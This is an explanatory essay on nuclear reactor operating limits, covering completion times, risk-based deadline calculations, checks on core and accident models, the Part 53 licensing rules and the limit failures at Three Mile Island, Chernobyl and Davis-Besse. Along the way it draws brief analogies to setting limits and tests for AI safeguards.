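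A completion time starts when somebody discovers the fault, which may be long after it began. If a diesel generator is equally likely to break at any point between monthly tests, it will on average have been broken for about 15 days when the operators find out. They then have three days to repair it. For hidden faults like this, the test interval affects how long the plant goes without its spare more than the completion time does. Many plants can now change their test intervals themselves, under an NRC-approved programme.

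### Where the 72 hours came from

Unlike the safety limits on pressure and boiling, the 72 hours allowed for a diesel did not come from calculations or experiments. The regulation gives no times. *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (Pietrangelo, 2006), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, notes that companies and the regulator settled the times when each plant got its licence, or in later amendments. The NRC says the times are based on operating experience, some insight into risk, and engineering judgement.

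The NRC guide recommends choosing completion times from the usual values of 8, 12, 24 and 72 hours, 7 days, 14 days and so on, because this makes the rules easier to schedule and audit. For consistency, it also recommends that a plant not get longer to deal with several broken trains than with one of them.

Lochbaum suggests using completion times as a guide to how important each piece of equipment is. An accumulator may have the wrong boron concentration for 72 hours but too little water for only 24, so the water probably matters more. All three valves that release steam to the atmosphere may be out of service for 24 hours, the same time allowed for one accumulator. This works as a rough guide, but a company may also ask for more time just because a repair takes longer. Lochbaum's example of a diesel generator rule gives operators seven days, while the Westinghouse template gives three.

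Operators worked to definite deadlines for years before anyone calculated what the deadlines should be, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar rule for AI safeguards. The people who set the deadlines relied on judgement, but they knew what each piece of equipment was for and had records of how often it broke.

### Calculating the risk of waiting

Since the mid-1980s the NRC has accepted probabilistic risk assessments as part of the case for changing a completion time. These estimate a plant's core damage frequency, the number of core-damaging accidents expected per reactor-year. The NRC guide multiplies the rise in that frequency by the length of the outage:

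extra core damage probability = (frequency with equipment out − baseline frequency) × time

The baseline allows for the usual amount of other equipment being out for maintenance. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is 2 per 100,000 reactor-years, and that it rises to 8 per 100,000 when a diesel is out. The difference is 6 per 100,000 per year. The extra probability then reaches one in a million after

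0.000001 ÷ 0.00006 = 1/60 of a year ≈ 6.1 days

and one in 100,000 after ten times as long, or 61 days. The standard 72 hours adds about half of one in a million.

For a permanent change, the 2011 guide treats the extra probability of core damage as small if it is below one in a million each time the plant enters the condition. At this plant, six days would meet the guideline, while seven would be slightly over it, at 1.15 in a million. For a one-time change, the extra probability can be as high as one in 100,000 if the company takes effective measures to reduce the risk. The limits are a tenth as high for a large early release, which is one big enough and soon enough to hurt people before they can leave. The NRC issued a revised edition of the guide in January 2021.

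A company that meets the NRC's risk figure must also prevent especially dangerous combinations of outages and have a way to spot others as they arise. The NRC calls its figures approximate and tells companies not to submit an application based on risk results alone. The specifications do not usually restrict how often a plant may enter a condition, so a limit on each outage does not stop a plant from having many. The NRC therefore also looks at the change in yearly risk.

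### Deadlines that change with the plant

Some companies can now calculate a new deadline each time something breaks. They follow NEI 06-09, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute that the NRC first approved in 2007. The NRC model text summarises the guidance's criteria.

The fixed completion time stays in the specifications, and the company may use it without calculation. If the repair needs longer, the company can extend the time until the extra core damage probability reaches one in 100,000, or the extra probability of a large early release reaches one in a million. The total cannot exceed 30 days. Once either probability reaches a tenth of its limit, or the company expects it to, the company must take steps to reduce the risk, such as postponing other work. It may not deliberately enter a state in which the core damage frequency is above one in 1,000 per year.

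In the invented example, the calculation gives 61 days, so the 30-day cap applies. By day 30, the plant would have used about half of its allowance. The company would have to start reducing the risk by day six, or earlier if it already knew that the repair would take more than six days.

Now suppose that on day five an important pump also breaks, and the core damage frequency rises to 50 per 100,000 reactor-years. The plant has used 0.8 in a million of its allowance of 10 in a million. At 48 per 100,000 per year, the remaining 9.2 in a million will last seven days. The new deadline is therefore day 12, although the diesel's condition has not changed. The company must calculate the new deadline within 12 hours of the pump failing, or within the fixed completion time if that is shorter. If the change is planned, it must do the calculation beforehand.

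If the fixed time ends before operators have finished checking whether other equipment shares the fault, the company must either use a higher probability of shared failure in the calculation or take extra precautions to protect the remaining equipment.

A company cannot use a calculated time when a system has lost its function completely. In the power supply rule, the template offers calculated times when one diesel is out, when one or two grid circuits are out, and when one of each is out. When both diesels are out, the two-hour limit stays fixed. In 2016, the NRC suspended its approval of an earlier version of the scheme, mainly because of provisions for plants that had lost every train of a system. The 2018 version excludes those provisions.

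A yearly check also requires that the risk from running beyond the fixed times add less than one in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency, and that the plant's total be below one in 10,000. Each time the example plant used the full 30 days instead of three, it would add about 4.4 in a million, so it could do that twice in a year but not three times.

### Are calculated times safer?

The best argument for calculated times is that fixed times mostly deal with one rule at a time. A plant with a broken diesel generator gets 72 hours to fix it, whether everything else works or several other systems are also under repair. A calculation can account for the whole plant, and the pump example shows how much that can matter.

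Longer times also avoid some shutdowns. The NRC acknowledges that the usual calculation leaves out the risk of shutting down. This matters most for equipment that a plant needs to shut down safely, such as a diesel generator. Including that risk would often favour keeping the plant running. But the NRC adds that the danger of shutting down does not by itself justify a longer time, and that the company should look for ways to make the situation less risky.

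Pietrangelo argues, more practically, that if a company can repair equipment while the plant is running, its specialists have fewer competing jobs than during a refuelling outage, and there is less to do in the outage itself. The draft guidelines predict that this flexibility will reduce risk, which is plausible, but the prediction comes from the industry that wanted the change.

The deadline can only be as good as the risk model. The NRC says that errors matter less here than in most uses of these models, because they tend to affect the baseline and the outage in similar ways. This is true of some errors. If the model leaves out an accident in which the diesels play no part, both frequencies are too low by the same amount, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But if the model underestimates how often the grid fails, the true difference between the two frequencies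 could be, for example, three times as large. The example plant would then reach one in a million after two days instead of six, and one in 100,000 after 20 days instead of 61. The 30-day cap would not keep it within the allowance.

The NRC has therefore put requirements for the model into the specifications. *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (Richards, Lashley and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a change that the NRC approved in September 2023. A plant that adopts it must list the hazards its calculations cover, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, and state how it assesses each one. It must keep the model up to date by a process that the NRC has endorsed, and report any newly developed method before first using it to set a deadline. Such a method needs an independent peer review, and the company needs NRC approval to use it while any of the reviewers' findings remain unresolved. If a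 company still underestimates the risk, NRC inspectors judge how serious the error is by how much core damage probability its assessment missed.

Longer outages are a problem even when the model is good. If several systems can each be out for longer, their outages are more likely to overlap. The NRC expects this to have little effect on average risk, but says the risk during an overlap can be large. When a company first proposes longer outages, there is also no experience with them. Analysts usually assume that the equipment will break as often as before. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since longer maintenance might make the equipment more reliable, but they have no data to test it.

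According to the NRC guide, most of the changes that companies proposed on the basis of risk assessments relaxed a completion time or a test interval. Under NEI 06-09, a risk calculation can lengthen a fixed completion time but not shorten it. If the calculation gave one day for some combination of faults, the specifications would still allow operators the fixed 72 hours, although a separate maintenance regulation would require the company to assess and manage the risk of the work.

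The safety benefit of a spare is the hardest thing to calculate. Plants have two diesels partly to guard against failures that nobody has thought of, and the model cannot include those. A month without one diesel may therefore add more risk than the formula suggests, and nobody can say how much more. The 30-day cap and the ban on calculated times after a complete loss of function are judgements about how far to trust the formula. In the diesel example, the cap halves the time that the model would allow.

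## How does the nuclear industry check the model behind its limits?

Most of a plant's limits are only as reliable as the calculations behind them. Engineers check those calculations against experiments before a plant runs, and operators keep checking some of them afterwards. One limit in the NRC template, LCO 3.1.2, requires the measured reactivity of the core to stay within 1% of the value the plant's engineers predicted. If the difference is larger, the operators have seven days to re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis and establish that the reactor can safely keep running. If they miss that deadline, they have six hours to reach mode 3, hot standby.

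### How boron reveals reactivity

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from just sustaining itself. If *k* is k-effective, then

reactivity = (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*

At steady power, *k* is 1 and the reactivity is zero. If *k* were 1.01, the power would rise and the reactivity would be about 1%, which engineers write as 1% Δk/k.

Fresh fuel has far more reactivity than the plant needs from day to day, because it has to last until the next refuelling. The plant cancels the surplus with materials that absorb neutrons, including the control rods and boron dissolved in the coolant. As the fuel burns, the surplus shrinks, and operators dilute the boron to keep the power constant. Before each cycle, engineers calculate the boron concentration the reactor should need at each stage. If the rods, temperatures and other conditions match those in the calculation, a sample of coolant shows how large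 the surplus really is.

The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants Bases* (2005) equates 1% of reactivity with roughly 100 parts per million (ppm) of boron, depending on the core. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers predicted 1,000 ppm and a sample contains 1,060. The core is running steadily with 60 ppm more boron than predicted, so the fuel has about 0.6% more reactivity than they thought. The plant would reach the limit at about 900 or 1,100 ppm. Chemists can measure boron much more precisely than this 100 ppm margin, so a measurement error is unlikely to cause a false alarm.

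A core with too much reactivity is harder to shut down. Too little is also a problem, because it means the calculations missed something, and every accident analysis depends on them to some extent. Analyses of a control rod suddenly leaving the core are especially sensitive to errors in these calculations.

The NRC attributes the 1% tolerance to "engineering judgment". A difference this large is more than normal operation should produce, so somebody should investigate, but it does not mark the point at which the core becomes dangerous. Nobody derived the number, just as nobody derived the 72 hours for a broken diesel. Setting it required only a sense of how well the predictions usually work. An AI developer could set a similar tolerance for its forecasts of a new model's abilities, provided that the forecasts were usually accurate enough for a miss to be worth investigating.

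Operators make the comparison after each refuelling, before they raise the power above 5%. They then usually repeat it every 31 effective full power days, a unit that counts a day at half power as half a day. During the first 60 of these days, they may shift the predicted values to match the measured ones. This removes any constant error, so later comparisons test whether the engineers correctly predicted how the values would change. But it also makes the limit looser than it looks. A prediction that was 0.8% out at the start, and drifted another 0.9% in the same direction after the shift, would be 1.7% out in total without breaking the limit.

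### Seven days to find the error

When the difference exceeds 1%, the engineers compare the state of the core with the inputs to their calculations. They also check that the plant is within the bounds of the safety analysis and review the models. The NRC lists three possible causes of the difference.

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The core's condition at the time of the sample did not match the prediction's assumptions | Recalculate the boron concentration for the actual conditions |
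| The core has physically changed in some unexpected way | Evaluate the change and correct it if possible |
| The calculation method is wrong | Revise the model to predict more accurately |

The first cause might apply, for example, to a sample taken soon after a power change, before the amount of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had settled. Whatever the cause, the engineers must also conclude that the core is acceptable for continued operation. They can then reset the predicted curve and keep running, with extra restrictions or tests if necessary. They have to find the cause first because resetting the curve without an explanation would hide the problem.

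The required action here is to work out whether the safety analysis is still valid. Most required actions involve repairing something, but in this case there may be nothing to repair. The design of the core largely determines how its reactivity will change, and operators can do little about it once the fuel is in place.

The NRC bases the seven days on the low chance of a design basis accident in that period and the time needed for the evaluation. Seven days is more than twice what the template allows for a broken diesel generator, even though a faulty core model could undermine many accident analyses at once. The longer limit still seems reasonable, because a 1% difference is a warning rather than an emergency, and engineers can make this comparison of boron concentrations only while the reactor is running.

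The comparison produces a single number, so two errors in opposite directions could cancel. Operators therefore have other evidence, such as instruments that show whether one part of the core is producing more power than another. They also test some of the assumptions in the safety analysis directly. For instance, each time the reactor's lid has been removed, they time how long every control rod takes to fall. The template allows no more than 2.2 seconds. If one rod is out of line with its group, they must reduce power to 75% within two hours and re-evaluate the safety analyses within five days.

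### Testing the accident codes

All these checks concern a reactor in normal operation, so they provide little evidence about whether a computer code correctly predicts what happens when a large pipe breaks. Because companies will not break a pipe in a working plant to test the codes, engineers compare them with experiments, records from operating plants and problems with known answers.

The NRC staff paper *Nuclear Power Reactor Testing Needs and Prototype Plants for Advanced Reactor Designs* (2017) describes two kinds of experiment for checking a computer code. A separate effects test isolates one process, such as boiling on a bundle of heated rods, and shows how far off the code's description of it may be. An integral effects test uses a large physical model of the whole system to see how the processes interact. Both are necessary because a code can describe the pumps, the steam and the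 fuel correctly one at a time and still predict their combined behaviour incorrectly.

Test rigs are usually smaller than a plant, so engineers also have to show that the results hold at full size. For a new reactor, the NRC staff suggest working up from components to whole systems and their interactions, with separate questions about instruments and human operators. The last question is whether the tests justified the safety claims. If they did not, the applicant has to rethink the tests or redesign the plant.

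Probabilistic risk assessments are harder to check because the accidents they cover are rare. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critique of faster nuclear licensing published by the AI Now Institute, recounts the history of the first big one, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study had uncertain data on how often equipment fails, and it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing. The NRC moved away from it in 1979. In March of that year, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown, and the study had ranked that type of accident among the most probable. This helped restore confidence in the method, although a single accident cannot show that an estimated frequency was right. The accident also showed that analysts had not taken enough account of human error.

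### Pessimistic models and realistic ones

Engineers can deal with an imperfect model by making it deliberately pessimistic. One example involves the moderator temperature coefficient, which describes how reactivity changes as the coolant warms. A negative coefficient keeps the reactor stable because warmer water slows the chain reaction. If the coefficient is positive, warmer water speeds the reaction up.

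A positive coefficient worsens an accident that overheats the core, while a strongly negative one worsens an accident that overcools it, because the cold water adds reactivity. Analysts therefore use the most positive value for overheating accidents and the most negative for overcooling accidents, and LCO 3.1.3 requires the real core to stay between the two. Operators measure the coefficient after each refuelling and again late in the cycle, when the boron has fallen to about 300 ppm. Analysts don't need to know its exact value at every moment, but they need to know which direction is dangerous, which can depend on the accident.

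Section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations requires analysts to show by calculation that emergency cooling after a pipe break would keep the fuel cladding at or below 2,200°F. At higher temperatures, the cladding reacts faster with steam and produces more heat. Analysts can choose among methods for the calculation.

Appendix K to the same regulations prescribes many of the pessimistic method's assumptions. Analysts normally start with the reactor at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error. They assume 20% more heat from radioactive decay than an early industry standard gives. Once the calculation predicts a boiling crisis at a spot on a fuel rod, they may not assume that efficient boiling resumes there while the system is losing pressure, even if conditions seem to justify it.

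Since 1988 companies have also been able to use a "best-estimate" model, which aims to describe the accident realistically. They must compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability, which the NRC usually takes as 95%, of staying within the limit. One common way to do this is to run the code many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random on each run. The chance that one run comes out below the 95th percentile of all possible results is 0.95. The chance that *n* runs all do so is 0.95 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59:

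0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The hottest result of 59 runs is therefore at or above the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. If it is below 2,200°F, the plant passes. But the statistics cover only the uncertainties that the analysts included in the model. If they left out a process, more runs would not reveal the omission.

A realistic model usually predicts lower temperatures than a pessimistic one, which may let a company run its reactor at higher power. But the company needs much more evidence, because it has to know how wrong the model could be. A pessimistic model needs less data and is easier to review, but it can hide how much margin the plant has, and its combined assumptions may describe an accident that could never happen.

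Section 50.46 also requires a company to report errors in either kind of model, or changes to it, to the NRC within 30 days if they alter the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F. The company must also propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. It has to add up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so an error of 30°F one way and another of 25°F the other way count as 55°F, even though the prediction has moved by only 5°F. This rule is sensible because two large errors that cancel don't show that a model is good.

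### Designs that nobody has run

A new type of reactor may have no operating records to compare with its calculations. Paragraph (e) of the eCFR's *§ 50.43 Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* sets extra NRC requirements for designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors the agency licensed before 1997, or that rely on innovative safety features.

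An applicant usually shows through analysis, tests, experience or a mixture of them that each safety feature works and that the features do not interfere with one another. Analysis cannot stand entirely on its own, because the applicant also needs enough data to judge the analytical tools for both normal operation and specified accidents.

The alternative is to test a prototype, a plant of the same size and design as the planned one but possibly with extra safety features. The NRC may impose extra conditions during the tests. According to the NRC staff paper, these could include a remote site, stronger emergency plans, a startup in stages, tighter operating limits in the technical specifications, or a short-term licence. The applicant estimates how uncertain its safety analysis is and how much the tests should reduce that uncertainty, then adds protection where the margins are too thin. If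 the tests go well, the NRC may allow the plant or later copies of it to run at higher power or with less restrictive trip settings.

The paper also records that the American industry had discussed such prototypes for many years but had never used one this way. A prototype takes a lot of time and money, and a company with enough data from elsewhere would rather avoid the restrictions. Some questions also can't be answered with a prototype. A test reactor may be better for finding out how much heat the fuel can survive, because its operators can take the fuel beyond the temperatures expected in the plant.

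Raising the power in stages is standard practice even for familiar designs. Operators test the equipment before loading fuel, then test the reactor when it first sustains a chain reaction, at low power, and as power rises to full. They can then compare predictions with measurements while the consequences of a mistake are still fairly small, although these tests cannot include a severe accident.

Designers can also add margin to allow for what they don't know. In a 1986 policy statement, the NRC said it expected advanced reactors to have more margin before they exceed safety limits, or simpler and more passive safety features, or both. A passive feature uses something like gravity or natural circulation instead of a pump, so it has fewer parts that can break, but engineers still have to show that the water will flow as they expect.

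### Part 53 and faster licensing

In April 2026 a new set of licensing rules, Part 53, came into force alongside the old ones. Companies can choose whether to use them. The NRC wrote them mainly because the existing requirements were designed largely for water-cooled reactors. Developers of other types, such as those cooled by gas or molten salt, had to ask for many exemptions, as Nuclear Engineering International explains.

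Part 53 keeps LCOs. The eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* defines them as the lowest levels of performance of safety-related equipment that will keep design basis accidents within the rule's safety criteria. Operators have the same duties as before when a plant does not meet an LCO.

Part 53 differs from the older regulation in two notable ways. First, it calls for limits on the inventory of radioactive material that could escape in a design basis accident. This limits the hazard itself, which is more direct than limiting the pressure in a pipe. Second, its LCOs apply only to equipment classed as safety-related. Other equipment that is significant for safety has separate controls on its availability, whereas under the older rule a risk assessment can lead to an LCO for such equipment.

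The NRC hopes that Part 53 will cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC finished the rule more than a year before Congress's deadline. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would help new reactors "safely move faster from concept to construction". The agency also expects less duplication between reviews and a more predictable path to approval. These aims are reasonable, since a rule written for one technology can waste effort when applied to another without making anyone safer.

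Guerra and Khlaaf wrote before the final rule and were criticizing the May 2025 executive order on the NRC, which gave the agency no more than 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor of any type. They object that this deadline applies "regardless of whether a safety record has been established". They argue that pressure for quick approval comes partly from AI companies that want electricity for data centres, and that the White House has weakened the NRC's independence.

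Guerra and Khlaaf's technical argument is about small modular reactors, which companies plan to build in factories and install in groups. They cite a count in which 62 designs were at the design stage, five were under construction and only four were operating. Supporters say that a small reactor has less radioactive material to release and can often cool itself passively. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that one event could disable several reactors on the same site, and that with so little operating data, engineers may miss how a small fault could spread.

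In one of their examples, the NRC's review of a NuScale design found that the passive emergency cooling could leave some of the water short of boron, which the reactor needs to stay shut down after an accident. This supports their warning about passive features, but it also shows a regulator finding the problem on paper. In 2022, the NRC also rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because the company had not supplied enough information.

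Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose using generative AI to write licensing documents. Some of their evidence comes from accuracy tests of models from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Their better argument, which does not depend on accuracy, is that the people responsible for a plant come to understand its risks by working through the safety case. A company that has AI write the safety case may therefore understand its own reactor poorly, even if the document is good.

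A review can be faster without being weaker if the time saved was being spent on exemptions and repetition. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely on earlier authorisation and testing by the Departments of Energy and War, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. That could avoid repeating tests, provided the earlier ones were thorough enough for a commercial plant.

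The harder case is an application that reaches its eighteenth month with too little data. The regulator could refuse it, as it did with Oklo, or approve a prototype with tight limits. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that it will feel pressure to approve the design anyway. Part 53 is too new for its results to show whether they are right, but it makes the question more important because it lets designers use risk analyses to decide which safety requirements they need. Those analyses depend on failure rates, which nobody has had much chance to measure for the newest designs.

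## When have nuclear operating limits failed?

Even a carefully calculated limit is of little use if operators cannot tell whether the plant is meeting it or do not know its purpose. Investigators found versions of this problem at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Davis-Besse in 2002. The first two accidents each destroyed a reactor, while at Davis-Besse workers found the damage before anything broke.

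### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor coolant, so the plant had emergency pumps to keep them supplied with water. These started as intended, but their water couldn't reach the steam generators because somebody had left a valve closed on each of the two lines.

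The specifications did not allow the plant to run with these valves closed. Physics Today, reporting on the inquiry John Kemeny led for President Carter, called it a "flat violation of the license conditions". Workers had probably closed the valves two days earlier for a pump test meant to show that the plant met an LCO, and then forgotten to reopen them.

The control room had a light for each valve. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency pumps were running but missed both lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other. According to a shift supervisor, the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Crews also did not systematically check the valves when shifts changed. Both conditions probably made the problem harder to notice. An operator found the valves closed and opened them after about eight minutes.

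This was the clearest breach of a written limit that night, but the Kemeny commission did not think it determined the outcome. A different valve, the relief valve on top of the pressurizer, did more harm. It opened as it should when the coolant pressure rose, but then stuck open. A light on the panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

The pressurizer normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. If it fills completely, which operators call "going solid", a small rise in temperature can raise the pressure sharply. The operators had learned from both training and written procedures not to let this happen. They also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system held. This works in an intact system, but the pressurizer had a hole at the top. Water surged up towards the hole while steam formed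 elsewhere in the system, so the level rose even as the system lost water.

About two minutes in, emergency cooling started automatically and pumped in roughly 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators saw a high and rising water level and thought there was too much water. They stopped one pump and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the event would have been fairly insignificant.

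Capping the pressurizer level to keep a steam cushion is sensible, and the NRC's current Westinghouse template still has an LCO that does so, usually at 92%. Such a limit does not require operators to turn off emergency cooling. But it had led these operators to focus on the level reading and protect it above others, and nobody had told them clearly when to stop trusting it. The coolant pressure was falling, which does not fit with a system that is too full, and they could have worked out from the pressure and temperature that the water was boiling.

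Another written limit had lost its effect because it was routinely exceeded. Under the plant's procedures, operators were supposed to close a backup valve because of leakage if the pipe behind the relief valve rose above 130°F, and a temperature of 200°F indicated that the relief valve was open. They had not closed the backup valve, and the pipe usually ran at 180 to 200°F, so they did not take a reading of more than 280°F as an alarm.

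Most of this had already happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and operators cut the emergency cooling because the pressurizer was filling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

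Within weeks of the accident, the NRC told plants of this type not to judge by pressurizer level alone. In most cases operators could now turn off the emergency pumps only after 20 minutes, and only if the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Plants also installed instruments that display this margin. The new rule is better because the margin is much more closely tied to the actual danger, that the fuel will be left without liquid water.

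### Chernobyl

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, blew up on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the coolant pumps. Soviet experts told a conference in Vienna that August that the operators had broken a series of rules, and an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the explanation plausible. The group changed its mind about much of it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), because some of the alleged violations turned out to be permitted. For example, the operators had supposedly ignored a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such ban existed, although the group thought it should have.

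The operators at Chernobyl broke one important limit. According to the plant's own page, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, every reactor parameter was within its permitted range before the test except the operating reactivity margin.

This margin, counted in standard rods, is the reactivity the core would gain if operators pulled out every control and safety rod. The name is confusing because a large margin means the core contains a lot of absorbing material. Nuclear Engineering International gives the numbers in the plant's rules.

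| Margin, in equivalent rods | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 28 to 32 | Normal at steady power |
| Below 26 | The chief engineer must authorise further operation |
| Below 15 | The reactor must shut down |
| 8 | Later estimate for 01:22:30, about a minute before the explosion |

The margin fell because xenon, which absorbs neutrons, built up in the core after the power came down. The operators had to withdraw more and more control rods to keep the reactor running.

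The operators could not easily tell how low the margin was. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes to process about 4,000 measurements, while an operator controlling the reactor at low power might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The computer also became unreliable around the time of the test. The IAEA group thought the operator probably did not know the margin during the critical part of the test. The automatic protection system did not use the margin either, so nothing would trip the reactor when it fell too low.

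A better display might not have been enough, though. According to the Soviet reports that the group drew on, the margin had also been below the minimum for several hours on 25 April, and the operator was probably aware during the test that it was shrinking. Nobody had explained to the staff that a low margin could make the reactor explode. They thought the rule existed to help them spread the power evenly through a very large core, so a low margin would have looked like an inconvenience during a difficult test.

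It could do so in two ways. The first has to do with steam. Water absorbs some neutrons, so in this design the reaction speeds up when water turns to steam, and the effect is stronger when few rods are in the core to do the absorbing instead. Calculations after the accident found that in a core with the usual mix of fresh and used fuel, each extra percentage point of steam added between 0.020% and 0.025% of reactivity. (The design documents had given the effect the opposite sign.) A rise of 20 to 25 points would then add

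20 × 0.025% = 25 × 0.020% = 0.5%

According to the group's figures, about 0.5% of neutrons appear after a delay. These delayed neutrons make reactors controllable. Once the added reactivity exceeds their share, the power can multiply in a fraction of a second, but the control rods at Chernobyl took 18 seconds to insert fully.

The other danger came from the rods. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out, so for a moment an emergency shutdown *increased* the reactivity at the bottom of the core. Western analysts suggested this effect after finding that they could not easily reproduce the power surge the Soviet experts had described with steam alone.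 The IAEA group concluded that the emergency shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor".

The rule therefore required a shutdown, but by the time the margin had fallen to eight rods, shutting down may have been what destroyed the reactor. A required action has to be safe in the state the plant will be in when someone takes it, and nobody seems to have checked whether this one was.

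The number 15 was a poor limit in any case, because it counted equivalent rods wherever they were. A rod starting from the edge of the core does not help in the first moments of a shutdown, because its tip is not yet where a small movement absorbs many neutrons. Two plants with a margin of 15 could therefore differ greatly in how quickly they could stop the reaction, but the staff apparently believed that any arrangement adding up to 15 was safe.

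The reactor's designers had reason to know this. They added the restrictions on the margin after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the graphite, and the chief designer's organisation told the other plants it would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods. It never imposed the limit, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would not arise. Nikolai Shteynberg, who chaired the Soviet commission that later cleared the operators of several charges, told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and its scientific supervisors had refused to give the commission their diagnostic data.

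After the accident, Soviet engineers redesigned the rods to remove the water below the graphite, made them drop faster, and added fixed absorbers to weaken the effect of steam. They also raised the normal margin to between 43 and 48 rods. The higher limit helped, but the physical changes probably mattered more because they made the reactor less dependent on operators knowing the margin.

### Davis-Besse

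The specifications for Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Ohio, clearly prohibited any leakage through the metal of the coolant system boundary. If operators found a leak, they had six hours to reach hot standby and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

Finding it was difficult. Valves and seals always leak a little, so the specifications separately allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources. Operators measured this with a water balance, comparing the water they added with the changes in their tank levels. The balance gives only a total, so it cannot distinguish a worn seal from a cracked vessel. The operator's *Root Cause Analysis Report* charts this leakage from June 2000 to February 2002 on a scale that goes up to only 0.4 gallons a minute, so the measured leakage was well within the one-gallon limit.

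A leak well within the limit can still do a lot of damage. At 0.1 gallons a minute, a tenth of what Davis-Besse was allowed, about 53,000 gallons escape in a year. If the water contains 1,000 parts per million of boron, it leaves behind about 2,500 pounds of boric acid as it boils away. The rate is only an example, since nobody measured the Davis-Besse leak by itself. Boric acid corrodes ordinary steel, and at Davis-Besse it corroded a cavity through more than six inches of the vessel head, around one of the nozzles through which the control rods pass. There, a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the coolant, though the designers had not meant it to hold the pressure.

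The NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry and the NRC had considered this possibility in 1993 and decided that serious corrosion was unlikely because somebody would detect a leaking nozzle first. That judgement relied on people and inspections as well as on the behaviour of steel, and by the late 1990s there was evidence against it at Davis-Besse. Workers found boric acid on the vessel head at successive refuellings and did not remove all of it. Deposits clogged the coolers that circulate air inside the containment. Rust-coloured particles blocked the radiation monitors' filters, so workers had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month.

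The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), a set of rough notes from its investigators rather than findings, suggests why none of this caused alarm. A 1996 report about the problem became one of the ten oldest unresolved reports at the plant. Several people helped clean the head without raising a concern, and a former vice president had not considered the acid there important. The plant was also late in cutting larger openings in the structure around the head, which would have made the head easier to inspect. The notes describe a plant where many people saw the evidence but nobody connected it to the limit.

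In 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the plant's nozzles. A nozzle cracked this way could in principle shoot out of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March 2002, and NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down. The agency shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

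The NRC based that compromise partly on an estimate of the risk of waiting. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the estimate was too low, and that even this low figure exceeded the risk the agency normally accepted. The calculation covered cracked nozzles but not the cavity in the reactor vessel head, which nobody knew about and only the postponed inspection would have revealed.

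Workers discovered the cavity in early March while repairing a nozzle. The NRC (2002) sent in an inspection team and told FirstEnergy that it could not restart the reactor without the agency's approval, which took two years. The task force called the event preventable. According to the Energy Department's summary, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on experience at other plants. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987. The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2003 the agency ordered regular inspections of vessel heads at pressurised water reactors.

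The right remedy is to inspect the steel directly, which shows whether the boundary is leaking. The limit of zero leakage through the boundary was clear and probably correct, but the routine water-balance check measured something else, so a low reading could not show that the plant met the limit. Tests of AI models often have the same weakness. Lowering the limit on the water balance would have helped a little.

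The leakage limit had also failed earlier, at Three Mile Island. In the months before the accident there, operators discarded bad results from their leak tests and manipulated others. In 1984 the company that ran the plant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over the tests.

### Does the long record vindicate the limits?

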